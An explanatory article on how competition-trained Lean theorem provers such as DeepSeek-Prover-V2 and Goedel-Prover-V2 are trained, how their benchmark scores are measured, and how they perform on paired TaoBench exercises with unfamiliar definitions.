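# How competition-trained Lean provers generalize beyond olympiad mathematics

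## What competition-trained Lean provers are and how they are trained

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which people write mathematical statements and proofs, and the computer checks every step. In the last few years, several research groups have trained language models to write Lean proofs without human help. Most of the training problems come from mathematical competitions, which supply many short, self-contained questions with known answers. The best-known tests of these models also come from competitions. The models have become very good at such problems, but mathematicians would like to use them on new definitions and unfinished research projects, and software engineers would like to use them on programs. Some proposals for guaranteed-safe AI also require machine-checked proofs about a world model, a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect its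 environment. Whether skill at contest problems carries over to any of these uses is an empirical question, and it helps to know first what the models were trained on.

### A theorem in Lean, line by line

Problem 7 of the 1984 AIME, an invitational contest for American high-school students, defines a function on the integers: f(n) is n − 3 when n is at least 1000, and f(f(n + 5)) otherwise. Contestants had to find f(84). Here is the problem in Lean, with a proof that Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search*, obtained from their model, BFS-Prover-V2:

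```lean
theorem aime_1984_p7
    (f : ℤ → ℤ)
    (h₀ : ∀ n, 1000 ≤ n → f n = n - 3)
    (h₁ : ∀ n, n < 1000 → f n = f (f (n + 5))) :
    f 84 = 997 := by
  simp [h₁, h₀]
```

The first line names the theorem, and the second introduces f, a function from integers to integers. The next two lines are hypotheses, labeled h₀ and h₁, that each give one half of the definition of f. The goal, f 84 = 997, follows the last colon. Because the goal includes the answer, 997, the prover only has to prove it, whereas the contestant had to find it.

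The words `:= by` open the proof. They are followed by a list of tactics, which are commands that transform or close a goal. This proof has just one, `simp`, which repeatedly rewrites the goal using the facts in the brackets and standard simplification rules. It turns f 84 into f (f 89), then f 89 into f (f 94), and so on. Once the argument passes 1000, h₀ begins to remove the f's. Some are added back along the way, but eventually only 997 = 997 is left.

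A tactic such as `simp` outputs a complete formal derivation, and the kernel, a small part of Lean, checks all of it. Users therefore have to trust only the kernel, not `simp`, which is a large piece of software. The check returns yes or no and takes no human time, which is why Lean suits machine learning so well.

Xin and colleagues set their one-liner beside a proof of the same theorem from another model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which runs to more than 2,000 lines. It opens with `have h₂ : f 1004 = 1001`. The tactic `have` states an auxiliary lemma, to prove on the spot and use later. To prove it, `apply h₀` invokes the first hypothesis and leaves the side condition 1000 ≤ 1004, which the arithmetic tactic `norm_num` settles; `rw` then replaces f 1004 by 1004 − 3, and `norm_num` does the subtraction. The proof goes on like this, value by value, down to f 89 = 998 and finally f 84. To the kernel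 the two proofs are equally good. (The comparison is the short proof's authors' own choice of example, so it says little about which model is better.)

Lean also has a placeholder for a missing proof, `sorry`. One could state f 89 = 998 and f 998 = 997 as two `have` steps, write `sorry` under each, and derive f 84 = 997 from them. Lean would confirm that the conclusion follows and warn that two proofs are missing. Splitting a goal this way is called decomposition, and several systems depend on it. *Gödel's Poetry* (Davis, 2025) describes one in which a general model writes such sketches and the system then fills the gaps, splitting them again where necessary. Lean can accept a sketch that makes no progress. Davis prints a GPT-5 sketch for the infinitude of the primes in which the last of five steps, left as `sorry`, is the theorem itself.

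Mathlib is Lean's main community library of definitions and proved theorems, which Xin and colleagues put at over a million lines. A proof can cite anything in it, though the AIME problem requires almost none of it.

### The training pipeline

Training starts from problems in ordinary language, which must be translated into Lean statements. Translating millions of problems by hand is impractical, so research groups use language models, a process called autoformalization. Xin and colleagues ran general-purpose models over two NuminaMath collections, which are public sets of competition problems with solutions, and fed Lean's error messages back to the models. With statements added from the Goedel project, they had about 3 million statements in total.

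Lean rejects badly formed statements, but it cannot detect a well-formed statement that means something other than the original problem. Such mistranslations are common. In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) had people examine a sample from existing Lean datasets, and over 80% of the problems that had resisted proof were mistranslated. They trained a new translator, starting from 50,000 statements written by Claude Sonnet 4 and using a second language model to judge the meaning. On 300 problems from the Omni-MATH collection, 228 of its translations passed, compared with 161 for the Kimina group's translator, but about a quarter of the new translator's attempts still failed.

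The next stage is a loop called expert iteration. In each round, the current model attempts the statements, Lean checks the attempts, the proofs that pass are added to the training set, and the model is fine-tuned on that set. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) use each round's attempts on hard problems that earlier rounds left unsolved, so the training set gradually gets harder. Xin and colleagues run about ten million proof searches per round.

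A model that trains on its own successful proofs tends to use a narrower range of methods. Xin and colleagues describe how their prover came to rely on a few kinds of tactics and strategies until its score stopped rising. To fix this, they re-solved the whole corpus with the current model, discarded much of the result, and retrained a fresh copy of the base model on the rest. In every round they also dropped the steps that the model already predicted with high confidence and the steps it rated least likely. They dropped the unlikely steps because, on inspection, these were mostly overcomplicated commands and seldom clever ones.

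The groups also generate extra statements. Ren and colleagues take the auxiliary lemmas from proof sketches and train on them as theorems. Lin and colleagues extract unfinished goals from failed proofs. They also ask a general model for easier versions of problems the prover cannot solve and harder versions of those it can. When a generated statement looks false, they add its negation. These statements all derive from the original problems, so they probably widen the range of difficulty more than the range of subjects.

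Reinforcement learning comes next, with rewards based on whether Lean accepts the model's proofs. In each step of DeepSeek's training, the model writes 32 proofs for each of 256 problems, and each proof earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The algorithm, GRPO, compares each proof's reward with the rewards of the other proofs for the same problem, in its simplest form by subtracting the group's average. If 4 of the 32 proofs pass, the average is 0.125, so each success gets +0.875 and each failure −0.125, and the model becomes more likely to write proofs like the successful ones. If all 32 fail or all 32 pass, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Training therefore favours problems of middling difficulty, and Lin and colleagues keep only those that the model solves some of the time but in no more than 75% of attempts.

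That rule matters outside the training distribution because a kind of theorem that the model never proves, even by luck, contributes nothing to this stage, however many examples of it the corpus contains. The first successful proofs of such theorems have to come from another source.

The starting examples often come from a larger model through distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Ren and colleagues began with a few hundred worked examples. They had DeepSeek-V3, a general model, break hard problems into lemmas, had a small prover prove the lemmas, and joined the resulting proofs to DeepSeek-V3's reasoning. According to slides by Li (2025), also titled *Kimina-Prover Preview*, Kimina-Prover started with about 20,000 examples, all from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Lin and colleagues collected the first proofs for Goedel-Prover-V2 by running DeepSeek-Prover-V2 at scale.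 Because Goedel-Prover-V2 learned partly from those proofs, when both models fail on the same sort of theorem, the second failure is weaker evidence than it would be from a model trained independently.

### Four provers

Provers differ in how often they use Lean. A whole-proof model writes the complete proof from the statement, and Lean checks it once at the end. A step-by-step model writes one tactic, gets the updated goal from Lean, and writes the next tactic, usually within a search that maintains several partial proofs at once.

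DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (April 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes whole proofs and comes in two sizes, with 7 billion and 671 billion parameters. It can reason in ordinary language before writing the Lean code. On contest problems, the large version produces about 6,750 tokens per attempt with this reasoning and about 760 without it. Ren and colleagues describe its training data as mostly high-school mathematics, mainly number theory and algebra.

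Project Numina and Moonshot AI's Kimi team developed Kimina-Prover. In *Kimina-Prover Preview*, Wang, Unsal and colleagues (2025) trained the first version from Qwen2.5-72B, a general model with 72 billion parameters, and released smaller versions with 1.5 and 7 billion. Kimina-Prover too writes whole proofs, after reasoning that mixes informal argument with fragments of Lean. Li describes the training statements as translations of natural-language problems but doesn't break them down by source.

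Goedel-Prover-V2 (August 2025), from a group led at Princeton, comes in 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions. It writes whole proofs and can use Lean's error messages to revise a failed proof, by default up to twice. Its training statements are translations of existing mathematics problems plus the manufactured variants.

BFS-Prover-V2 (September 2025), from ByteDance, is the one model of the four that builds proofs step by step. It has 7 or 32 billion parameters. A general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, can plan for it by proposing a list of lemmas, which the prover then attempts one at a time. Xin and colleagues say the prover's corpus consists mainly of high-school competition problems.

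The training data is described as "mainly" or "predominantly" competition problems, but nobody reports how much of it comes from elsewhere. DeepSeek's fine-tuning data includes a public synthetic set with variants of problems from ProofNet, a collection of exercises from undergraduate textbooks. Xin and colleagues list Mathlib and a dataset of Lean code from public repositories among the sources of their 3 million problems, though their description of building the corpus mentions only NuminaMath and the Goedel data. The general models these provers are built on were very likely trained on Mathlib too, since it is public code. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) reports that ByteDance went further with this later system, training it on textbooks the company had formalized itself, including Graduate Texts in Mathematics. The provers are therefore competition-trained to different degrees, Seed-Prover 1.5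 noticeably less so than the other four.

*TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the datasets for training and testing provers rely almost entirely on Mathlib's definitions. So even when a prover's training data contains few of Mathlib's advanced theorems, it may use only Mathlib's definition of the real numbers.

### pass@k

Provers sample their proofs at random, so a score means little without the number of attempts. The standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is a valid proof. It suits Lean because the proof checker can pick out a valid proof from the k attempts without human judgment.

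One could estimate pass@k by making exactly k attempts per problem and counting the problems with a success, but that is noisy. The usual method is to make n attempts, with n at least k, count the c successes, and ask how likely a random choice of k from the n would be to contain at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and the fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts fail. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

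Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at a theorem and 2 succeed. For k = 1 the formula gives 2/64, about 3%. For k = 32 the chance of missing both successes is (32 × 31)/(64 × 63), or 0.246, so pass@32 is about 75%. The same model on the same theorem looks hopeless by one figure and strong by the other. (Treating 2/64 as the true success rate and computing 1 − (62/64)³² gives only 64%; that shortcut is biased downwards.)

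Lin and colleagues found that late in training their model's pass@1 rose while its pass@32 fell, because its attempts had become too similar. They recovered some variety by averaging the trained model's weights with those of the base model. Variety matters for unfamiliar theorems, because proving them may depend on a rare, unusual attempt.

Papers also count attempts differently. One attempt by Goedel-Prover-V2 in self-correction mode can include three complete proofs. Xin and colleagues mark BFS-Prover-V2's scores "accumulative" and give no number of attempts, so the scores are hard to compare with a pass@32 result.

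### miniF2F and PutnamBench

miniF2F is the standard test. It has 488 problems, half for validation and half for testing, from the AIME, the AMC (an easier American contest) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, together with problems from MATH, an existing dataset, and some custom ones. Only 20 of the 244 test problems come from the International Olympiad, while 130 come from MATH. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solves 128 of those 130 with 8,192 attempts each, and 10 of the 20. *REAL-Prover* (2025), on a prover that searches Mathlib for useful theorems, remarks that miniF2F problems often make little use of the library.

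PutnamBench contains problems set since 1962 in the Putnam competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. Its subjects include analysis, linear and abstract algebra, combinatorics and probability. The scores in the table below are for versions with 644 and 658 problems, and a later version has 660.

The table gives the reported scores, with the number of attempts per problem in brackets. Kimina's figures come from Lin and colleagues, except for its first-version miniF2F scores.

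| Prover | Date | miniF2F test | PutnamBench, problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover Preview, 72B | April 2025 | 68.9% (32), 80.7% (8,192) | 10 (192), by the 7B copy |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671B | April 2025 | 82.4% (32), 88.9% (8,192) | 22 (32), 49 (1,024) |
| Kimina-Prover, later 72B version | by August 2025 | 84.0% (32), 87.7% (1,024) | not given |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | August 2025 | 88.1% (32), 92.2% (8,192) | 43 (32) |
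| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B, with self-correction | August 2025 | 90.4% (32), 92.6% (1,024) | 57 (32), 86 (184) |
| BFS-Prover-V2, 32B | September 2025 | 86.1% | not given |
| BFS-Prover-V2, 32B, with Gemini planner | September 2025 | 95.1% | not given |

Published figures differ slightly. Lin and colleagues credit DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with 47 Putnam problems where Ren and colleagues claim 49, and *Seed-Prover 1.5* lists Goedel's 86 as the result of 64 attempts instead of 184. These discrepancies don't change the overall comparison. The last row deserves more caution because Gemini does much of the planning, so the 9 added points are not evidence of what the competition-trained model can do alone.

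The gap between the two columns is the more interesting part. Goedel-Prover-V2 solves over 90% of miniF2F and about 13% of PutnamBench, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 falls from 89% to 7%. Both benchmarks consist of competition problems stated with Mathlib's definitions. A prover can lose most of its score, then, without leaving competitions, and a low score on some other kind of mathematics does not by itself show that unfamiliarity was the cause. (Putnam problems do also draw on undergraduate subjects that are scarce in the training data, so even here difficulty is not the only thing that changes.)

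The best systems have nearly saturated both benchmarks. In August 2024, the strongest miniF2F results in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (2024) were a little above 60%, and *BFS-Prover* (2025) reached 73% the following February. By September 2025, ByteDance's first Seed-Prover had scored 99.6%, according to Xin and colleagues. Davis cites scores of 99.2% on miniF2F and 70% on PutnamBench for Hilbert. This system pairs a general reasoning model with a specialized Lean prover.

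Seed-Prover 1.5 raised the PutnamBench figure to 88% in December 2025. It is an agent that sends Lean one lemma at a time, searches Mathlib, and can run Python code. On its own, the agent solved 359 of 660 problems, or 54%. The rest of the gain came from a larger workflow in which one model writes an informal proof and another turns it into a sketch. Old Putnam problems and their solutions are widely available online, so part of any PutnamBench score could come from memorization. But the system also solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 contest, which were new, within nine hours. Agents built on general models, with no special training in Lean, have since solved nearly all of PutnamBench. Among the four provers in the table, the best published result there is still Goedel-Prover-V2's 86 problems.

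## What counts as generalization and how a drop is measured

Provers score much lower on PutnamBench than on miniF2F, though both draw on competition problems, so a lower score on new problems is too crude a test of generalization. A more specific test is transfer, which means success on statements that differ from a prover's training statements in a specified way. Five such differences matter for the uses people have in mind.

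The same mathematical concept can be defined in different ways in Lean. In topology, a perfect set is a closed set with no isolated points. Mathlib had no definition of a perfect set when ProofNet, a collection of textbook exercises, first came out, so the original version of ProofNet spelled out the condition. A later version uses Mathlib's `Perfect`. A mathematician would move freely between the two on paper, but in Lean someone first has to prove them equivalent, as *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out.

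Statements also differ in abstraction. The AIME problem about f(84) involves particular integers, so `simp` could calculate the answer, but a theorem about every commutative ring has no such numbers. In a research project, a theorem may depend on dozens of definitions and lemmas from the project's other files. A statement might also be about a program, for instance that a sorting function always returns a list in ascending order.

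Finally, the form of the task can differ. Competition-trained provers mostly learn to prove whole theorems, whereas people working in Lean often want to fill one missing step, marked by `sorry`, in a half-written proof. For *SorryDB*, Letson, Sarra and colleagues (2026) collected such gaps from public projects. They suspect that the format itself puts some provers at a disadvantage.

Most new benchmarks change several of these at once. For example, a proof gap in a research project is usually abstract and also uses the project's own definitions, so we can't tell from a low score which difference caused it.

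### What else lowers a score

A prover's score may drop simply because the new problems are harder. *RLMEval* (Poiroux, Bosselut and Kunčak, 2025) tested provers on theorems from six Lean research projects, and scores tended to be lowest in the projects with the longest human-written proofs. Length is only a rough measure of difficulty, since a proof can also be long because Mathlib lacks a lemma it needs.

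Scores may also come from different numbers of attempts, or from different models with the same name. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's best miniF2F score, 88.9%, comes from the 671B version with 8,192 attempts per problem. Poiroux and colleagues ran the 7B version with 128 attempts and compared its results with that version's own miniF2F score, 75.6% with 32 attempts. The model had more attempts on the new benchmark, which if anything makes the drop look smaller.

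Lean and Mathlib change quickly, and a proof that works in one version can fail in another because a lemma was renamed. Letson and colleagues list this as one possible reason specialized provers did poorly on their benchmark. Benchmarks change too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues name five widely used variants of miniF2F and note that papers often don't specify which one they used. An old version of Lean can also raise a score. Before version 4.20, a bug let the tactic `apply?` report success without producing a theorem that had passed the kernel's usual check. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug.

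Missing context may also cause a drop. Poiroux and colleagues ran the same theorems with and without the projects' auxiliary lemmas, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scored about six points higher with them. Because the prover and theorems were the same in both runs, the difference comes from the added lemmas.

Some benchmark statements are false as written, usually because someone left out a hypothesis or mistranslated a formula. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements from four datasets. Small versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover then solved 3 and 2 of the corrected statements, respectively. The errors had therefore prevented a few successes, but the provers would have failed on most of these problems anyway.

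Mistakes can also make a statement too easy, and miniF2F has both unprovable and overly easy statements. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, found 16 unprovable statements among the 488 and many more that omitted part of the original problem or added a helpful assumption. On their corrected test set, a small version of Goedel-Prover-V2 scored 74.2% instead of 82.0%, even though it could now prove 8 of the 13 test problems that had been unprovable. Some of the decline may also come from the corrected wording being less familiar to the model. A drop measured from the original miniF2F therefore probably uses a starting score that is several points too high. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) reports mistakes in 118 entries in ProofNet's Lean 4 versions, nearly a third of the total. Benchmarks about programs contain false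 statements too.

Contamination, meaning that the training data included the test problems or their proofs, raises scores. On a new benchmark it hides part of a drop, so Poiroux and colleagues argue that any leak would make the provers' true ability even lower than their poor results suggest. On the old benchmark it inflates the starting score, which makes the drop look larger. Letson and colleagues reduce the risk by using gaps that the projects have not yet filled, but this means they don't know how many of those gaps anyone could fill.

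### Different problems, or the same problems twice

Most reported drops come from unpaired comparisons, in which a prover attempts two different sets of problems. These comparisons can show that a prover is of little use for a certain kind of work, which may be all a mathematician wants to know, but they cannot show why.

Testing a second system on both sets can partly show whether a drop is due to harder problems alone. Suppose a specialized prover falls from 80% on contest problems to 10% on a new benchmark, while a general model falls from 60% to 30%. The new problems seem harder for both, but greater difficulty alone would probably not reverse their order. The specialized prover probably has some further weakness, which could be unfamiliarity with the subject or just trouble with long prompts.

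A paired comparison presents the same mathematics in two forms, one familiar and one unfamiliar. Taylor and colleagues stated 150 analysis exercises twice, once with a textbook's own definitions and once with Mathlib's. If the model, the number of attempts and the Lean version also stay the same, a drop can't come from harder theorems.

"The same mathematics" is hard to define. Logical equivalence is too weak a requirement, because any two proved theorems are true and therefore imply each other. Two statements should count as the same mathematics only if a short, routine argument leads from one to the other. In *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) produced 5 to 15 rewrites of every miniF2F problem, each with a Lean-checked certificate of equivalence. They still had to remove by hand the rewrites that had changed the mathematical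 content.

A prover is success-invariant if it has the same chance of proving any two equivalent statements. None of the three provers in the main experiment met this standard. With 8 attempts per problem, the 7B version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scored 61.7% on the original test problems and 59.7% on randomly chosen rewrites. On the validation problems, its score fell much further, from 78.4% to 71.1%, probably because the model was more closely fitted to the original wording of these problems, which developers use to choose between versions of a model.

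These rewrites stayed within Mathlib, so rewording alone can apparently lower a prover's score by two to seven points. A paired test of unfamiliar definitions should show a clearly larger drop than that before anyone attributes it to the definitions. Rewording can also help. Olejniczak and colleagues found problems on which DeepSeek-Prover-V2 failed all 64 attempts at the original and succeeded in all 16 attempts at a rewrite. A large difference on a single pair is therefore weak evidence in either direction.

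Paired problems can also differ in how much work they take in Lean. For *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) had experts reformulate 30 problems. In one original, the prover must show that the weighted averages of three points fill a certain triangle. In the new version, it must show that this triangle is the smallest convex set containing the points. A prover could reduce the new version to the original, but it would first have to find or prove that the weighted averages form the smallest convex set. New definitions can similarly add work by preventing the prover from using Mathlib's ready-made lemmas. A paired drop may therefore occur because the proofs are longer, even if the prover can use the new definitions perfectly well.

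### Points, percentages and small counts

Suppose prover A goes from solving 80% of problems to 60%, and prover B from 20% to 10%. A has lost 20 percentage points and B only 10, but the relative loss (the drop divided by the starting score) is 25% for A and 50% for B. Both measures are legitimate, but "a drop of 25%" is ambiguous, because from a starting score of 80% it could mean a fall to 55% or to 60%.

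The size of a drop also depends on the number of attempts, even when both scores use the same number. Imagine a prover whose every attempt has a 5% chance of success on familiar statements and a 1% chance on unfamiliar ones:

| Attempts per problem | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Drop in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 4.0 | 80% |
| 32 | 80.6% | 27.5% | 53.1 | 66% |
| 1,024 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 | 0% |

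The prover is equally skilled in every row. The effect is milder but still present in real benchmarks, which mix easy and hard problems. Olejniczak and colleagues measured a 7.3-point fall on validation problems with 8 attempts, which shrank to 4.2 points with 64.

Hard benchmarks raise a different problem, because they leave very few successes to count. Suppose three provers solve 3, 2 and 0 problems out of 100, and treat the problems as a random sample from a large supply of similar ones. A prover with true success rate p would fail on all 100 with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That probability is 2.5% when p is 3.6%, so the 95% interval for the prover with no successes runs from 0 to 3.6%. For the other two, each end of the interval is the rate at which a result at least that extreme would have a 2.5% chance:

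| Solved out of 100 | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6% to 8.5% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| 0 | 0% to 3.6% |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the three provers reliably. If two equally good provers had three successes between them, all three successes would belong to the same prover about a quarter of the time. But if each of the three provers had solved 50 of 100 comparable contest problems, each of these results would be a large, clear drop.

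A paired test depends only on the problems that a prover solves in one version but not the other. In *MathAdv*, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved six problems only in the original form and none only in the new form. If the form made no difference, a 6–0 split in either direction would happen about 3% of the time. Several other systems split 4–2, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 69% of the time. Yuan and colleagues put more weight on the overall pattern: 11 of the 14 systems did better on the originals, and none did better on the new versions. But all 14 attempted the same 30 pairs, so a few reformulations that were simply harder could have produced the whole pattern.

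Unprovable statements are easier to correct for. If 10 of 100 statements are unprovable, a prover that can prove 80% of the provable ones will score about 72%, and one that can prove 5% will score about 4.5%. Both scores are a tenth too low, and dividing by 0.9 corrects them, provided the faulty statements would be of typical difficulty once fixed. Errors at this rate could reverse a close comparison between two benchmarks, but they could not explain a fall from 80% to 5%.

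### Questions to ask about a reported drop

- Did the same model, at the same size and with the same number of attempts, produce both scores?
- Is the drop in percentage points or relative to the starting score, and how many problems does it represent?
- In which respects do the new statements differ from the training statements, and does the test change more than one of them?
- Is there evidence that the new problems are no harder, such as a paired version or another system's scores on both sets?
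- Did the prover have the definitions and lemmas that a person doing the same job would have had, and did it run in a version of Lean that it knew?
- Has anyone checked both benchmarks for statements that are false or too easy?
- Could the training data have included proofs from either benchmark?

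## Theorems stated with unfamiliar definitions

Mathematicians often begin a project with a new definition, which may have no counterpart in Mathlib. The best evidence of how competition-trained provers perform with such definitions comes from TaoBench, a set of paired analysis exercises that Taylor and colleagues published in March 2026. The provers did much worse with the unfamiliar definitions. However, most of the drop comes from one textbook chapter, and unfamiliarity is not the only possible cause.

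### Two ways to define a limit

A definitional framework is the set of definitions behind a piece of formal mathematics. Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I* and Mathlib have different frameworks for limits. Take the claim that g(x) approaches L as x approaches x₀ within a set E. Here it is in Tao's Lean version of his book, and then in Mathlib:

```lean
Convergesto E g L x₀
Tendsto g (nhdsWithin x₀ E) (𝓝 L)
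```

`Convergesto` is the definition that students learn: for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |g(x) − L| < ε for every x in E within δ of x₀.

`Tendsto` is a relation between filters, which are collections of sets that obey a few rules. The filter `𝓝 L` consists of the sets that contain every number close enough to L, and `nhdsWithin x₀ E` consists of the sets that contain every point of E close enough to x₀. The Mathlib line means that whenever a set A belongs to `𝓝 L`, the set of points that g sends into A belongs to `nhdsWithin x₀ E`. To recover the student's definition, let A be the interval from L − ε to L + ε. Then g must send every point of E within some positive distance δ of x₀ into A.

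Because `Tendsto` is defined using filters, it also covers limits of sequences, one-sided limits and limits at infinity, so a single proof in Mathlib can establish a general fact about all of them. However, none of Mathlib's lemmas about `Tendsto` apply to `Convergesto` until someone proves the two equivalent.

### Building the pairs

Tao's Lean companion to the book constructs many standard objects from scratch. Taylor and colleagues took 150 exercises from ten of its chapters. Whole chapters were too long to include, so each exercise needed a short file with the definitions its statement relies on. Language models told only to make a file compile sometimes changed the mathematics, for example by declaring that every sequence is a Cauchy sequence, which can make the goal trivial. The researchers therefore used a program called JiXia to trace everything a statement depends on. An agent then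 copied those definitions from Tao's files and revised the result until Lean accepted it. People who knew both analysis and Lean checked the files, and the final pipeline produced correct context for all 150 exercises.

To make the Mathlib twins, GPT-5.1 rewrote each exercise with Mathlib's definitions, using web search to look them up. A second prompt then asked GPT-5.1 whether the two versions were equivalent. Preserving the meaning was harder than satisfying Lean: the pipeline recorded 154 failures of equivalence and 79 compilation errors, all on 30 of the exercises. Human judges graded the resulting pairs. They rated 108 as fully equivalent and 31 as nearly equivalent, with the same intent and proof strategy but slightly different statements, and they corrected the remaining 11. (The main text of the paper gives a different count, 33 translations with issues.)

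### How far the scores fell

The researchers gave each prover 128 attempts at every statement:

| Prover | Tao's definitions | Mathlib's definitions | Drop in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7B, without reasoning | 57 of 150 (38.0%) | 82 (54.7%) | 16.7 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7B | 62 (41.3%) | 104 (69.3%) | 28.0 | 40% |
| Kimina-Prover, 8B | 33 (22.0%) | 75 (50.0%) | 28.0 | 56% |
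| Goedel-Prover-V2, 8B | 56 (37.3%) | 106 (70.7%) | 33.3 | 47% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | 74 (49.3%) | 109 (72.7%) | 23.3 | 32% |

Taylor and colleagues describe the average drop as roughly 26%. This figure is in percentage points, since the five drops in the table average 25.9. In relative terms, the provers lost about 41% of their successes.

Chance is very unlikely to explain the 35-problem difference between the two versions. Even if the problems that Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved in each version overlapped as little as possible, a difference this large would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times.

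The drop depends heavily on how many of Tao's own definitions an exercise needs. On the 35 exercises that need none, the average score was 67% for Tao's version and 68% for Mathlib's. The gap exceeded 40 points on exercises that need five to nine, and on the 34 that need ten or more, the averages were 6% for Tao's version and 53% for Mathlib's. These percentages are consistent with an average over six models, so they probably include GPT-5.1 as well as the five runs in the table. If so, the totals imply a gap of less than 7 points on exercises that need one to four definitions.

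The near-tie on the 35 exercises with no local definitions also helps to rule out differences in file setup as the explanation. In the two pairs of files printed in the paper, the Mathlib twin imports the whole library and removes Lean's limit on computing effort, while Tao's version imports selected parts and keeps the default limit. If such differences had much effect by themselves, they should have lowered the scores on those exercises too. The effort limit could still matter for longer proofs.

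### Mostly set theory

The chapters contribute very unequally to the gap. Set theory accounts for 64 of the 150 exercises, and for 161 of the 194 successes that the five runs lost between them. The percentages below come from adding up the paper's results by chapter:

| | Set theory, Tao's | Set theory, Mathlib's | Other chapters, Tao's | Other chapters, Mathlib's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five prover runs, 128 attempts | 26% | 76% | 46% | 54% |
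| GPT-5.1, 8 attempts | 64% | 80% | 43% | 53% |

With Tao's definitions, the provers' scores fell by 50 points in set theory but by only 8 in the other nine chapters combined. In those nine chapters, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 without reasoning did slightly better with Tao's definitions, solving 41 exercises instead of 37.

Tao builds sets from axioms in that chapter, so Mathlib's lemmas about sets don't directly apply. Results vary across the other chapters. Every prover failed all six of Tao's exercises on series, though most could solve several of the Mathlib twins. On the real numbers, the average score was slightly higher for Tao's versions than for Mathlib's. The 8-point figure includes exercises with no local definitions, which lower it. If all 35 of those lie outside set theory, the drop on the remaining 51 is about 13 points.

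The headline figure of 26 points depends heavily on the mix of exercises. It would probably have been much smaller on a benchmark with fewer set-theory exercises, and larger on one made up entirely of exercises with ten or more local definitions.

### General models and missing context

Taylor and colleagues also tested three general models, with 8 attempts per exercise instead of 128. GPT-5.1 solved 97 of the Mathlib twins and 78 of Tao's versions, a drop of 12.7 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 91 to 69 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 105 to 71. All three solved fewer of the Mathlib twins than Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, but GPT-5.1 solved more of Tao's versions than it did, with a sixteenth of the attempts.

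The change in ranking suggests that the provers have a weakness that GPT-5.1 doesn't share, mainly in set theory. GPT-5.1 lost only 16 points there, but elsewhere it lost about as much as the provers did. The drops are hard to compare because the models had different numbers of attempts. But extra attempts can't explain GPT-5.1's lead in set theory, since it solved 41 of Tao's 64 exercises with 8 attempts, while Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved only 25 with 128.

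In another run, the provers saw Tao's statements without the definitions. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B fell from 74 successes to 46, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 from 62 to 44, and Kimina-Prover only from 33 to 30. The exercises they solved in this run either needed no local definitions or used a few that resemble Mathlib's. Many of the proofs also used Mathlib constructions to bypass the point of the exercise.

Taylor and colleagues infer that provers do not reliably benefit from local definitions, which "can be actively harmful". But every prover scored higher with the definitions than without them, so the scores do not support the claim of harm. Kimina-Prover does seem to have gained very little from the definitions.

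### Backwards induction and the squeeze theorem

Two of the exercises show how a change of definitions can make a proof longer or leave it about the same.

Backwards induction is the principle that if P(m + 1) always implies P(m), and P(n) is true, then P(m) is true for every m up to n. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved the Mathlib version in 64 of 128 attempts and Tao's version in none.

Mathlib contains the principle as `Nat.decreasingInduction`, so a prover that has learned the name has little left to prove. Tao's version starts from a new type of natural number, with a zero and a successor operation written `++`. It defines addition by recursion on the first number, with 0 + m = m and (n++) + m = (n + m)++, and defines m ≤ n to mean that n = m + a for some a.

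One way to prove the result is by induction on a, showing that P(m + a) implies P(m):

- If a is 0, we need to know that m + 0 = m.
- To get from a to a++, we need to know that m + (a++) = (m + a)++. The assumption about P then leads from P((m + a)++) to P(m + a), and the induction hypothesis does the rest.

Tao defines addition by recursion on the first number. Both equations concern the second, so although they look obvious, neither is true by definition and each needs its own induction. They are the first two lemmas about addition in Tao's book, so a student who reached this exercise could use them, but the file the prover received includes neither.

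Still, a model that solves about 90% of miniF2F should be able to do two short inductions, so the new type probably also contributed to its score of 0 out of 128. For instance, the model may have kept trying tactics such as `omega`, which does linear arithmetic on Lean's standard natural numbers but not on Tao's.

In the squeeze theorem, f(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ h(x) on E, f and h both approach L at x₀, and the goal is to prove that g does too. With Tao's definition, one takes an ε, finds a δ for f and another for h, and uses the smaller, which keeps g(x) between L − ε and L + ε near x₀. With Mathlib's definition, one has to translate the inequalities into statements about filters and then apply the library's squeeze theorem.

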